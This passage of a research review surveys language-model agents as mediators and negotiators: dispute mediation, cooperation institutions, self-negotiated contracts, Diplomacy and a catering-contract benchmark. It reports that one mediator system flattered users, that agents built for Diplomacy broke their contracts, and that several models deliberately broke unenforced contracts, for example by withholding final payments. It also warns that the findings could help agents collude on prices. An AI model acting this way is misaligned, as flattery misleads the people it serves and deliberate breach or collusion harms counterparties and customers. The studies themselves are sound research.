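The evidence on joint gains is weaker. Hale and Gratch added up the points that both sides earned, counting a walk-away as zero. The AI's advantage over the human mediators grew with integrative potential, but the interaction was only marginally significant (β = 0.37, p = .056). It was significant for the seller's points alone (β = 0.39, p = .04) but not for the buyer's (β = 0.27, p = .16). The AI suggested a trade at 38 per cent of its opportunities, compared with 7 per cent for the human mediators, who tended to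 say that both sides would have to compromise without saying how.

The experiment found no clear effect on whether disputants walked away, the outcome that matters most for preventing conflict. The seller or the buyer did so in 47 per cent of disputes with an AI mediator, 54 per cent with none and 58 per cent with a human, differences that chance could easily produce (p = .53). The human mediators were also untrained and did no better than having no mediator, so beating them is a modest achievement. A trained mediator might not have tried to reduce the anger quickly, since most professionals in a survey that Hale and Gratch cite encouraged disputants to express their emotions freely.

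### Finding out what people want

Mediators in the jersey experiment could see both sides' priorities on the screen, but a real mediator has to discover them, often in private conversations before the parties meet. In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, Bergen and Kraus (2026) built a system for these conversations, which busy mediators often skip. It uses GPT-4o in four roles: conducting the conversation, estimating what the person wants, checking each reply before it goes out, and writing a summary for a human mediator.

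Thirty-eight students prepared for a dispute with two fictional roommates over chores, quiet hours and guests. Twenty talked to the system for eight to ten minutes, and 18 talked to a professional mediator. The system inferred the students' preferences with a typical error (root mean square, which weights large misses heavily) of 0.61, compared with 0.95 for the professionals. Students' trust in their mediator rose by about the same amount in both groups.

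The system also flattered people. Nearly 37 per cent of its messages affirmed what the student had said, about twice the professionals' rate. Its students rated the disputed issues slightly more important afterwards (up 0.20 on a five-point scale), while the professionals' students rated them less important (down 0.36). A mediator makes a dispute worse if it leaves people less willing to give way, even if they feel understood. Bergen and Kraus rewrote the instructions so that the system would push back more, and in a second study of 22 students the share of affirming messages fell to 17 per cent. But the students did not go on to negotiate in either study, so nobody knows whether the better guesses would have led to better deals.

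Tessler and colleagues' Habermas Machine, published in *Science* in 2024, is a system for finding common ground between people's opinions. As Bergen and Kraus describe it, language models draft statements for a group discussing a social or political issue, and another model ranks the drafts by predicting each member's preferences. This resembles a mediator's search for terms, but a large difference is that people can endorse a statement about a disputed island without anyone having to give up the island.

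Lena Slachmuijlder, a peacebuilding practitioner, argues more generally in an essay for the Kroc Institute that AI systems designed to be agreeable smooth over disagreements, and that people who get used to them lose the ability to live with conflict. She favours testing whether people on opposing sides feel that a text represents them fairly even if they still disagree. She does not discuss the Habermas Machine, but one could apply this test to it.

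### Simulated disputants

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research*, replaced all the people in a mediation with language models. They took 330 civil disputes from a database of China's Supreme People's Court and ran more than 14,000 mediations, mostly with the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 in every role. In some runs, they assigned one or all of the parties a style of handling conflict from a standard questionnaire. They counted a mediation as a success if every party accepted the mediator's final proposal.

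| Style | Success with one such party | Success with all parties alike |
|---|---|---|
| None specified | 82% | 82% |
| Collaborating | 93% | 99% |
| Compromising | 95% | 99% |
| Accommodating | 88% | 97% |
| Avoiding | 54% | 37% |
| Competing | 29% | 11% |

Legal experts who compared 20 of the simulations with mediations written by other experts saw little difference on most points. The models therefore imitate people convincingly in written mediations, which makes the simulation useful for studying human disputes. But some of its results are weak evidence about agents that act for a principal. When Chen and colleagues added misconduct such as deception to a case, the success rate fell to 36 per cent, which they attribute to the anger people feel at being wronged. The model was reproducing what a wronged person would do, whereas a purchasing agent that discovers a false description might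 simply recalculate its offer.

The figures for competing parties may be more relevant, because those parties were following an instruction that a real principal could give its agent. But Chen and colleagues' disputants had no money or goods of their own at stake, so they lost nothing if mediation failed. The AI buyer in the jersey experiment had a points table, but it too was standing in for an angry customer. To learn what mediation does for agents with aims of their own, researchers would have to give both sides something to lose and run the same disputes with and without a mediator.

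### What is left of the job

Calming anger may still be part of a mediator's job when both disputants are software, though it seems to be the part they need least. Warm prompts kept talks going between copies of GPT-4o-mini, so tone affects some models, whether or not they feel anything. A mediator that rewrites hostile messages might therefore help them too, but an agent designed to ignore tone would not benefit.

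A mediator between AI agents still has to search for trades, but much of the search becomes arithmetic. The jersey dispute has only 48 possible settlements, and a program given both sides' points can score them all at once. It is harder to get each side to report its points honestly. Hale and Gratch's sellers had no reason to misstate theirs, because their bonus depended on what they had declared. An agent bargaining for a principal could get more in return for a refund by exaggerating how many points it loses by giving one.

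Private information therefore still needs a remedy, and a mediator who tries to provide one faces Kydd's credibility problem. If a developer trains an AI mediator to produce as many settlements as possible, nobody should believe its warnings. Hale and Gratch gave their human mediators the same incentive by paying them a bonus only if the parties agreed. A mediator for AI agents might avoid this problem if it had very reliable information, perhaps from the agents' own records, but the agents would then have to trust it with their secrets.

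Software could also do something that Kydd rules out for people. He mentions a branch of economics in which the mediator is an "automaton" that collects confidential reports and sometimes deliberately lets a conflict happen. Suppose B tells such a program whether it is tough or soft. If B says "soft", the program gives A 80 and B 20. If B says "tough", the program picks at random between a split of 70 to 30 and ending the talks, which means war. A soft B gains nothing by lying, because it would get 30 half the time and a war worth 10 the other half, an average of 20. A tough B gets 30 either way. The chance of war falls from one in four to one in eight.

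A human mediator could not run this scheme. Once B has said "tough" and the draw has gone against it, everyone can see that a 70 to 30 split would be better than fighting, and a person who wanted peace would propose it. Soft parties would expect that proposal and so claim to be tough. A program can follow its rule anyway, provided that the parties cannot reopen the talks without the program. The parties would also have to agree to use the program. A averages about 74 under this scheme but 78.75 by demanding 90, so it would refuse the scheme if it were free to make that demand.

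A mediator can make a concession easier for leaders to defend. This matters less to an AI agent, which has no voters, but the agent's principal may answer to voters or a boss. A purchasing manager, for example, might approve a concession more readily if an independent mediator had proposed it.

None of the AI mediators in these experiments could guarantee anything, because they only produced text and a guarantee needs money, force or control over what the parties can do. The company that runs a marketplace could provide a guarantee by holding deposits from both agents. Unlike a foreign government's attention, that guarantee need not fade over time. But the parties' demands could change quickly. If one principal replaces its agent with a much stronger model a month after the settlement, it may expect to do better by reopening the dispute. The deposit will then hold that principal to the deal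 only if the deposit is larger than the expected gain.

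## Four human institutions tested on language models

People have other ways to discourage cheating besides holding deposits. They deal repeatedly with the same partner, ask about a stranger's reputation, let someone both sides trust act for them, or sign a contract with penalties for breaking it. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested these four methods on language models. The researchers know of no earlier study that compared such arrangements on the same AI agents.

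All four institutions are remedies for the commitment problem. The players in these experiments know every payoff, so the results don't show whether the institutions work when players have private information.

### What models do without help

The researchers used four social dilemmas. One was the prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as before, so each player earned 2 points if both cooperated and 1 point if both defected.

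In the public goods game, each of three players has one point and can keep it or put it into a common pot. The pot grows by half and the three share it equally, so a player who contributes a point gets only half of it back. Each player ends up with 1.5 points if all three contribute and 1 point if nobody does.

In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each seller earns that amount. Otherwise the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2. If both ask 5, either could earn 6 by dropping to 4. Repeating this reasoning, both end up asking 2. The sellers cooperate by keeping prices up, which customers would call collusion. Tewolde and colleagues warn that agents could use the paper's findings to collude.

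In the trust game, an investor decides whether to hand over more money while the recipient decides whether to share the proceeds. Each gets 10 points if both cooperate and 4 if neither does. If the investor hands over more money and the recipient keeps everything, the investor gets 0 and the recipient gets 20.

The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, the small open model Qwen3-30B, and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one that reasons in writing before it answers and one that doesn't. Each prompt used neutral labels for the actions, such as A0 and A1, and included an instruction to maximise the model's own total points.

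Without any arrangement, the average payoff was 0.07 on a scale where 0 is what players earn if everyone defects and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates. The newer models defected almost every time. The older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, though only about a fifth of the time in the public goods game.

In a game played once, defection is the correct choice for a player that cares only about its own points. This baseline therefore mainly shows that the newer models work out the payoffs correctly. An agent whose principal also cares about the other side has different payoffs and may not face a dilemma.

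*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) had attributed this kind of behaviour to reasoning, after finding that models with stronger reasoning cooperated less in public goods games. But Qwen3-30B and the non-reasoning Gemini also defected in Tewolde and colleagues' games. Qwen was told to think step by step, so it is a poor test of what happens without reasoning, but Gemini had to answer without any explanation. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that companies now train even non-reasoning models on reasoning that other models wrote.

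However, some models that answer without reasoning do cooperate. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in nearly every round of a public goods game. But switching reasoning off doesn't reliably make a model cooperative, and it is hard to tell how much of the difference between these studies comes from the models rather than the set-up.

### How each arrangement changes the prisoner's dilemma

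Under repetition, the same two players keep meeting. After each round there is an 80 per cent chance of another, and each player can see what both did in the last three rounds. Suppose A and B both cooperate until someone defects, and defect from then on. If A defects now, it gains 1 in this round, because it gets 3 instead of 2. It then gets 1 instead of 2 in every later round. On average there are 0.8 / (1 − 0.8) = 4 later rounds, so it loses an average of 4. With these payoffs, the threat of permanent defection is enough to sustain cooperation whenever the chance of another round is at least one half. This works only if the players don't know which round is the last, because they would defect in it, and would then have no reason to cooperate in the round before.

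Under reputation, each player meets a new, randomly chosen partner every round and sees a record of that partner's past. This lets strangers punish a cheat. But punishing means defecting, and a player who sees only the punisher's record may mistake the punishment for cheating. Tewolde and colleagues therefore tried two versions. The simple version shows the partner's recent rounds. The detailed version also shows what the other players in those rounds had done before, so that a player can judge whether a defection was deserved. One rule that works with the detailed version is to consider every player good at first, and bad only after it defects against a good partner. Players then cooperate with good partners and defect against bad ones.

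A delegated mediator makes the move for any player that asks it to, following a rule that everyone can read in advance. In the prisoner's dilemma, a good rule is to cooperate if both players delegate and to defect if only one does. Player A's points under this rule are as follows.

| | B cooperates | B defects | B delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| A defects | 3 | 1 | 1 |
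| A delegates | 3 | 1 | 2 |

A never does worse by delegating than by defecting, and does better if B delegates too.

The agents had to design the mediator themselves. Each one proposed a rule for which action the mediator would take if one player delegated to it and which if two did. Each agent then saw all the proposals and approved as many as it liked. The proposal with the most approvals won, with a random draw to break ties. The agents could then delegate to the winning mediator or move for themselves.

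A contract attaches a transfer of points to each action. Suppose a player who defects must give the other 2 points. If the other player cooperates, defecting now earns 3 − 2 = 1, while cooperating earns 2. If the other player defects, cooperating earns 0 + 2 = 2, while defecting earns 1, because the two transfers cancel out. Cooperating is better whatever the other player does, and if both cooperate, neither has to give up any points.

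The agents proposed contracts and voted on them as they did with mediators. Each agent then decided whether to sign the winning contract, which took effect only if every agent signed. Once it took effect, the experimenters' software made the payments, so no agent could refuse to pay or argue about what had happened. Both would be possible if the agents had to carry out the contract themselves.

### Why self-interested players could cooperate

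Tewolde and colleagues prove that each arrangement can sustain cooperation between players who care only about themselves. Their theorem covers any outcome that every player prefers to some Nash equilibrium of the game, such as mutual defection. With a mediator or a contract, players can reach that outcome in an equilibrium whose threats are credible, meaning that a player who had to carry one out would not do better by backing down. The same is true of repetition and detailed reputation if another round is likely enough. For simple reputation, they prove only that players can reach the outcome in a Nash equilibrium, which may rest on threats that nobody would carry out.

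The proof uses an idea from folk theorems, which are older results about repeated games. The players follow a plan that leads to the good outcome, and any departure from it sends everyone back to the bad one. Under repetition, the departure is a defection. With mediators and contracts, it can come earlier, if the players choose the wrong proposal or somebody refuses to sign, and everyone then plays as if there were no mediator or contract. No player wants to trigger this punishment because it leaves everyone worse off, and once it starts, no player gains by resisting it because the bad outcome is an equilibrium.

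But universal defection is also an equilibrium under each of these arrangements. If A expects B to defect in every round, or to reject every contract, A can do no better than to defect too. The theorem therefore can't predict how often real agents will cooperate or which arrangement will help them most.

Some familiar methods fail even in theory. A mediator who only recommends moves doesn't change the payoffs of a one-off prisoner's dilemma, and neither does talk between the players.

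### Which arrangements worked

Every combination of models played each game three times under most arrangements, and each model made 8,586 decisions in total. The average results, converted to the scale from 0 to 1, were as follows.

| Arrangement | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
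| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Simple reputation | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Detailed reputation | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Delegated mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Contracts beat mediation on average almost entirely because of the public goods game. In the prisoner's dilemma the two were nearly equal, with repetition close behind, and in the trust game repetition did best. Tewolde and colleagues rely on totals because three runs are too few to say much about any one pairing of models. Reputation was weak in all four games, so that finding is safer than the order of the top three.

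Contracts may have been easier to follow than mediation. Once a good contract is in force, a player only has to recognize that cooperation now has a higher payoff. With a mediator, the player has to work out what will happen if the others delegate too. GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate. GPT-4o sometimes identified delegating as its best move but still chose at random to "stay unpredictable". It averaged 0.24 under mediation, compared with more than 0.85 for Claude and both versions of Gemini.

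Voting helped because the group often needed only one well-designed proposal. In the public goods game, 94 per cent of the proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection, whatever the other players did. The trust game was harder, and only half to two-thirds of most models' proposals did this.

A contract can raise the players' combined payoff and still leave one of them worse off. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen averaged 1.78 points while Claude averaged 0.85, less than the 1 point it would have kept if nobody had contributed. Claude's score varied a great deal between runs. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes overly nice under contracts.

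The researchers also ran a stag hunt, in which players do best by hunting a stag together. Nobody gains by deserting a partner who turns up, so the only risk is that the partner won't. A successful joint hunt earns each player 5 points. The models averaged 3.67 with no arrangement, 4.33 with contracts, 4.71 with mediation, 4.79 with repetition, and 4.96 with simple reputation. This nearly reverses the order in the dilemmas. Reputation may be enough for agents that only need reassurance. Contracts confused the weaker models here and are more useful when players are tempted to cheat.

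### What happens when people drop the losing models

The averages in the table are for a population in which every model is equally common. In practice, people would presumably stop using agents that did badly. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this with replicator dynamics, a method from evolutionary game theory in which types that earn more become more common.

Each model starts with a sixth of the population. At every step, the program multiplies a model's share by e^(0.1u), where u is the model's average payoff against the current mix, and then rescales the shares to add up to one. If two models each had half the population and earned 2 points and 1 point, their shares after one step would be about 52.5 and 47.5 per cent. The program recalculates the payoffs for the new mix and repeats the process 1,000 times.

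With no arrangement, selection lowered the average from 0.07 to 0.02 as the more cooperative models disappeared. With repetition, the average rose from 0.59 to 0.99, and with mediation or contracts it rose to 1.00. The researchers could not test selection with reputation, because partners change every round and no model has a fixed payoff against another.

No model learned anything in this process. The high scores mean the models that did best also cooperated with each other, so a population of them has little conflict. In one case, Qwen came second in the mixed population but second to last by the end, probably because the models it had profited from had become rare.

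This is encouraging for anyone who worries that competition will produce ruthless agents, but the contest had only six entrants. A principal could build an agent specifically to exploit the survivors, and Tewolde and colleagues leave that test to future work. A population that started with many more defectors might also have reached a different outcome, since universal defection is an equilibrium too. Newer models have since replaced those in the study. They may handle mediators better than GPT-4o did, but they may also be better at finding weaknesses in another agent's proposed contract.

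The result for repetition is the most striking because repetition needs no trusted software to make moves or payments. The players only have to meet again and recognise each other. Even that could be harder for AI agents than for people, since a principal could rename a cheating agent or replace it with a different model between rounds.

### Do people use reputation better?

People often cooperate with strangers who have a good reputation, but the models did poorly with reputation, so the method doesn't seem to carry over to them. Tewolde and colleagues contrast the models' results with the closest human study they know, *Direct versus Indirect Reciprocity* (Dufwenberg, Gneezy and colleagues, 2001). Direct reciprocity means returning a favour to the person who did it. Indirect reciprocity involves a third person, as when people help a stranger because of how that stranger treated others.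 Tewolde and colleagues interpret the study as suggesting that people give more when reciprocity is indirect.

The contrast is weaker than it sounds, because the human experiment had little to do with reputation. In the direct version, senders gave money to receivers, the experimenters multiplied it, and the receivers could send some back. In the indirect version, a receiver could send money only to a different sender, without knowing what that sender had given and with no record to consult. Stanca (2007), in *Measuring Indirect Reciprocity*, reports that senders gave more in the direct version. Receivers returned a larger share in the indirect version, but the difference was not statistically significant. The experiment tested whether people who have received a kindness pass it on, and Tewolde and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that this is a different kind of reciprocity.

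*Cooperative Behavior and the Frequency of Social Interaction* (Duffy and Ochs, 2008) offers a better comparison. Students played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs ten times those the models faced. Each student earned 20 points if both cooperated and 10 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 30 and the other earned 0. After each round, there was a 90 per cent chance of another. Students in fixed pairs came to cooperate as they gained experience. Among students who changed partners at random, in groups of 6 or 14, defection quickly became the norm, and showing them a partner's past actions or payoffs made little difference. When the researchers moved a cooperating group from fixed to random pairs, cooperation broke down immediately.

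People in this experiment therefore did better with repetition than with reputation, just as the models did. In several other human experiments that Stanca reviews, though, people were more willing to help those with a record of helping others. Most of these experiments were games in which one person decided whether to give and the other only received, so the giver didn't have to worry about being exploited in the same round.

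Cooperation can unravel in a similar way among people and language models. Duffy and Ochs describe a theory by the economist Kandori in which one defection spreads through a group because each victim then defects against someone else. Among the models, all but the two Geminis held back contributions or undercut their partners at least half the time in the first round of the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma. Models then defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time against partners who had just defected. If partners keep changing, a few early defections could therefore spread through the whole group.

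Tewolde and colleagues also see a similarity in how people and models use a record. The models did slightly better with simple reputation than with the detailed version, and people seem to judge each other by simple rules, such as whether somebody helped last time. The similarity is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. When the researchers varied the length of the record and the chance of another round in the prisoner's dilemma, the models did better with simple reputation in three of the five settings and with detailed reputation in two. In an experiment by Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels, people cooperated more when they had more detailed information. Stanca reports that knowing whether a partner had helped last time increased cooperation, and also knowing how that partner's previous partner had behaved increased it further.

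A good reputation is worth more to a player who expects more rounds, so reputation should work better as another round becomes more likely. In the prisoner's dilemma with simple reputation, however, the models' score fell from 0.54 to 0.41 to 0.32 as the chance of another round rose from 70 to 80 to 90 per cent. Scores under repetition barely changed, which is consistent with theory because all three probabilities are well above one half. The models mostly justified their choices by self-interest and equilibrium, but a player who actually reasoned that way would not cooperate less when its reputation mattered more.

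A longer record of past rounds did not help language models cooperate, perhaps because they handle long histories badly. In *The Memory Curse*, Llama 4 Scout cooperated 54 per cent of the time in a trust game when it could see one past round, and 10 per cent when it could see 80. Reputation systems for AI agents might therefore work better with a short summary of an agent's history than with the complete record.

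### A shared fishery

Real disputes over a shared resource are messier than these games, in which each player has at most four moves. GovSim, a simulation Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024, is somewhat closer to real disputes. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes its agents as fishermen who repeatedly decide how much to catch from a common stock and discuss it between catches. The stock recovers if they leave enough fish. The game ends after 12 months, or earlier if the stock collapses.

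Only a small fraction of the original models sustained a shared resource. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes most of the failures to an inability to reason about the long-term consequences of taking too much, and cites later work in which agents did better when they explicitly considered the future. When a resource is shared, better reasoning should increase cooperation, because an agent that destroys the stock loses its own future catch. But in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, better reasoning leads a selfish player to defect. Whether reasoning models cooperate less may therefore depend largely on whether cooperating benefits them in the situation they face.

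Agents can also write the fishery's rules. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents voted on rules, which software enforced. When fish were abundant, self-government raised the share of communities that survived intact by 22.5 percentage points. The advantage disappeared when scarcity was severe enough to be fatal. This may be because the theorem about mediators and contracts applies only when there is an outcome that every player prefers to the bad one. If there are too few fish to keep everyone alive, voting cannot produce such an outcome, and an agent that would starve under the rules has nothing to gain by accepting them.

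## Contracts that AI agents write, keep and break

In Tewolde and colleagues' experiments, software collected whatever a signed contract required, so agents could not break their contracts as people can. A written contract records what each side promised, so neither can later claim to have agreed to something else. It also reduces what a side can gain by breaking its promise, because that side may have to compensate the other. Both effects depend on a court that can read the contract and take money from a party that refuses to pay.

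Experiments on AI agents differ in how much contract enforcement they provide. In some, software carries out every term. In others, a cheated agent can only stop dealing with the agent that cheated it.

### Hold-up and incomplete contracts

Suppose a house is worth £230,000 to a buyer and costs a builder £180,000 to build. They agree on £200,000, half of it in advance. Once the house is half built, another builder would charge £150,000 to finish it. The first builder can therefore demand almost £150,000 for the second half instead of the agreed £100,000, and paying that is still cheaper for the buyer than switching. She ends up paying nearly £250,000 for a house worth £230,000 to her. If she expects this, she won't sign, and they lose a deal that would have left both better off.

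Economists call this the hold-up problem, a commitment problem that arises when one side has to pay or invest first and can't easily go elsewhere afterwards. A fixed-price contract solves it as long as a court would make the builder repay anything extra he extracts.

But suppose the builder hits rock under the foundations, and the contract doesn't state who pays for the drilling. He asks for another £30,000, and a court will find it hard to tell whether this is a fair claim or another hold-up. Sajja and Zimmermann (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, distinguish two ways a contract can be incomplete. The terms may leave open what a party should do, or events may make it impossible to do what the terms require. They expect AI agents to make detailed agreements much cheaper to negotiate. This could leave fewer gaps, but only if the agents anticipate problems such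 as the rock.

### Contracts that software carries out

Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) built a board game called CT-Bench, described in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, in which two language models negotiate a contract and then play under it. Both start in one corner of a 16-square board and try to reach the opposite corner. Entering a square uses up a chip of the same colour. The start and goal are green, and half of the other squares are red and half are blue. Each player has two green chips, but the rest of one player's chips are all red and the rest of the other's are all blue. A player that reaches the goal gets 20 points plus 5 for every chip it has left, while a player that doesn't reach it gets no points.

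Players can promise to pay for some of each other's moves. A player can still refuse to pay when the time comes, so an agent that accepts help first can leave its partner stranded.

The benchmark has 80 boards. Both players can finish alone on 20 of them, and neither can on another 20, because each needs two chips from the other. Only one player needs help on the remaining 40, which Wyse and colleagues call asymmetric. Six models (GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, two Llama 4 models and two Qwen 3 models) each played against a copy of themselves, with instructions to be selfish.

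Before the first move, the players had eight turns to agree on a contract, which took one of three forms. A coded contract lists squares and which player gives a chip for each. Software transfers the chip when a player enters a listed square, and a player with no chip left to give scores zero for the whole game. A worded contract covers the same kind of deal without a list, so a judge model rereads the negotiation and decides whether the agreement covers a move. In a points contract, each player offers the other up to 20 of its own points if it reaches the goal, and software makes the transfer at the end.

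| Contract | Joint score (share of best possible) | Games in which both finish | Informal promises broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 60% | 32% |
| Points | 78% | 62% | 30% |
| Coded | 89% | 79% | 29% |
| Worded | 75% | 57% | 33% |

Only the coded contract made much difference overall. Players also kept making promises alongside their contracts, and they broke these about as often as before (last column).

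On the boards where each player needed the other, both players finished in 61 per cent of games without a contract, 79 per cent with a contract written in code and 46 per cent with one written in words. Errors by the judge probably do not explain the last figure. Of the 1,155 moves it approved, three should have been refused, although this check would not reveal moves that it wrongly refused.

The worded contracts seem to have failed because they were incomplete and the models treated them as complete. Contracts of both kinds covered about 2.6 squares per game, while the two players together needed four chips from each other. The players had to arrange the rest through informal promises. Those with coded contracts proposed 3.0 such deals per game, compared with 1.4 for those with worded contracts. Models with worded contracts cited the contract as a reason for 94 per cent of their refusals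 to trade, compared with 74 per cent for models with coded contracts.

On the asymmetric boards, coded contracts raised the weaker player's average score by 68 per cent and left the stronger player's about the same. The stronger player had little selfish reason to sign these contracts, yet nearly half of them gave both players the same number of squares. A more calculating agent would probably have demanded something in return for its help or refused to give it, so this result may not hold for better models.

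The points contracts give an idea of how an agent might charge. In one sample negotiation, the stronger GPT-4.1 demanded all 20 of the other's finishing points and settled for 18, with nothing in return. In another test, GPT-4.1 in the stronger position secured a net 12.9 points when it could see the other player's situation, but only 5.1 when it couldn't. (Here, private information protected the weaker side.)

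The points contracts helped surprisingly little, even though a player that will receive 18 points if its partner finishes should be willing to give up a chip worth 5. The contract only gives the player an incentive to help, and the model still has to recognize this and act on it at the right moment. A coded contract needs no such reasoning once the players have signed. GPT-4o had similar trouble with delegated mediators.

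### Does the contract replace trust?

Wyse and colleagues also ran a version of the game in which players swap chips on the spot, so nobody has to rely on a promise. Coded contracts raised the joint score only from 81 to 84 per cent of the maximum in this version, compared with 77 to 89 per cent when players had to trust each other. A smaller gain is to be expected if contracts help mainly by solving the commitment problem.

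The clearest evidence comes from games between different models, on boards where each player needs the other. Qwen-3-30B kept only 6 of the 133 promises to GPT-4.1 that came due. GPT-4.1 averaged between 0 and 3 points without a contract, depending on who moved first, and about 50 with a coded contract. Qwen also scored higher with the coded contract.

Claude Haiku 4.5, by contrast, kept all 81 of its promises to GPT-4.1, which kept about three-quarters of its own. The coded contract lowered this pair's joint score from about 132 to 120. Each pairing played only 20 boards in each order, so the figures are rough, but a contract seems to help an agent most when its partner would otherwise cheat, and partners that can already trust each other may do better without one.

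Some boards recreate the situation of the half-built house. One player controls both squares next to the goal, so it can accept its partner's help along the way and then refuse to pay for the partner's last steps. Without a contract, players in this position broke 30 per cent of the promises that came due there. A points contract, which gave them a share in the partner's success, reduced this to 21 per cent.

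### Agents that learn to commit

The models in CT-Bench had learned about contracts from human writing before they played. Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, used agents that started with no such knowledge and learned by trial and error (reinforcement learning). At each step, every agent proposes an action for itself, sees what the others have proposed, and decides whether to commit. If all commit, the game carries out the proposals; otherwise, they all act freely.

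In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents learned to propose cooperation and commit to it almost every time, but to defect almost every time when there was no joint commitment. Training taught them to use the commitment device but did not make them more trustworthy without it. Agents that trained with no device, or that could only offer each other payments, also ended up defecting.

Two features of the training helped. When agents adjusted their proposals, they took into account how the changes would affect the others' willingness to commit. One version of the training also penalised proposals that would leave any player worse off than if everyone acted independently, though each agent could still reject any proposal. With this penalty, groups of up to ten agents agreed on joint plans more than 99 per cent of the time in a public goods game.

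Zhu and colleagues also tried a game in which the players can't both gain in the same round. If one gives way, it loses 1 and the other gets 2, and otherwise both get 0. Agents that could commit to only one round at a time found no deal. When they could commit to several rounds at once, they learned to take turns, and each gained 1 every two rounds. Fearon suggested taking turns as a way to settle disputes over things that can't be divided, but this requires a contract that lasts until the second player gets its turn.

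### Broken agreements in Diplomacy

An earlier study by Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, dropped the assumption that agents have to keep their contracts. *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy* (2022) describes agents built to play Diplomacy, a game about seven European powers before the First World War. Players negotiate, then write their orders in secret, and the rules don't oblige anyone to keep a promise. Instead of talking, the agents exchanged formal contracts that restricted the moves two players could make in the coming turn.

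The study used two negotiation protocols. Under the first, called Mutual Proposal, two players have a contract if both propose it to each other. Under the second, Propose-Choose, players first make offers, then each chooses among the contracts open to it, and a contract holds if both of its parties choose it. To find good contracts, the agents simulated how the game might continue under each one and compared the results using the Nash bargaining solution, which Zhu and colleagues describe as a way to maximise the product of the two sides' utilities. If one deal gained the players 4 points each and another gained them 7 and 2, they would choose the first, because its product is 16 and the other's is 14.

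When contracts were binding, agents that could negotiate beat agents that couldn't. Kramár and colleagues then introduced "deviators", which agreed to contracts and broke them. A simple deviator ignored the contract and made the move it would have made without one. A conditional deviator assumed that its partner would keep the contract and chose the move that best exploited this. Both did better than the honest negotiators, and the conditional deviator did much better.

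The researchers tried two defences against deviators, which are players that break contracts. Some agents stopped negotiating with a player that had broken a contract with them. Others, called sanctioning agents, changed their own goals to include making the deviator do worse. Both defences reduced what a deviator gained by breaking contracts, but sanctioning reduced it much more. When the researchers trained a deviator against sanctioning agents, it learned to keep nearly all its contracts. It broke a few late in the game, when it had a lot to gain and the others had little chance to retaliate.

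Punishment can therefore partly replace a court, but only while the cheat still has something to lose. The punishers also need a reason to keep punishing. An agent that attacks a cheat may use up moves that could have helped it win, so an agent that cares only about its own result may prefer to leave the punishing to others. Kramár and colleagues designed their sanctioning agents to keep punishing cheats, but a principal who wants to win might not do the same.

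### Contracts with no enforcement

In ContractSim, a benchmark by Sajja and Zimmermann, a customer and a caterer negotiate a contract for deliveries of pizza, pasta and soup. Each side then carries out its part over 11 weeks that alternate between payment and delivery, starting and ending with a payment. There is no court or other third party to punish cheating, so a party that feels cheated can only stop paying or stop delivering.

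Three models from 2026 (Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol) negotiated in every pairing, in six settings. They reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations, but about 15 per cent of the contracts would, on average, have left at least one side no better off than no deal. In one highly uncertain setting, where ingredient prices could as much as triple, half an order might fail to arrive, and some of the stock could spoil, only 3 of the 9 pairings produced contracts that, on average, would have left both sides better off.

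A much simpler program did better, finding contracts that benefited both sides even in that setting. It opened with an ambitious demand and gradually lowered it as the deadline approached. The models also left out clauses that could have helped with the uncertainty, such as one that lets a caterer make up a shortfall the following week. They added such clauses when the researchers suggested it, but their contracts became little easier to fulfil, which suggests that models can easily negotiate more detail without foreseeing what will matter.

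Sajja and Zimmermann tested whether models keep contracts by giving each model 180 ready-made ones. The partner was a program that kept to the contract for as long as the model did, but the models often broke the contract.

| Model | Contracts broken first, as customer | Contracts broken first, as caterer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 27% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 44% | 16% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90% | 29% |

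A program designed to keep its contracts still failed as a caterer 2.8 per cent of the time, because of bad luck with supplies. The models did not break contracts noticeably less often when the terms were easier to meet, so difficulty does not explain the rest of their breaches. In a preliminary analysis, another model read the agents' reasoning and classified about 94 per cent of the customers' breaches as deliberate, but 56 per cent of the caterers'. The other breaches came from poor planning or misreading the contract.

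GPT-5.6 Sol typically withheld the last payment once it had received all the food. The caterer then had nothing left to withhold in return, a familiar problem when both sides know which round is the last. In one example, Claude Opus 5, as the caterer, stopped delivering once the remaining payments no longer covered its ingredients. A human caterer might make the same calculation, but would also have to consider that the customer could claim damages.

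The agents behind the 90 per cent figure had instructions to maximise their own utility, and withholding the last payment does that, just as defecting does in a one-off prisoner's dilemma. But a principal could easily give a similar instruction, such as "get me the best result", without thinking about breach. No people played the game, so there is no human figure for comparison.

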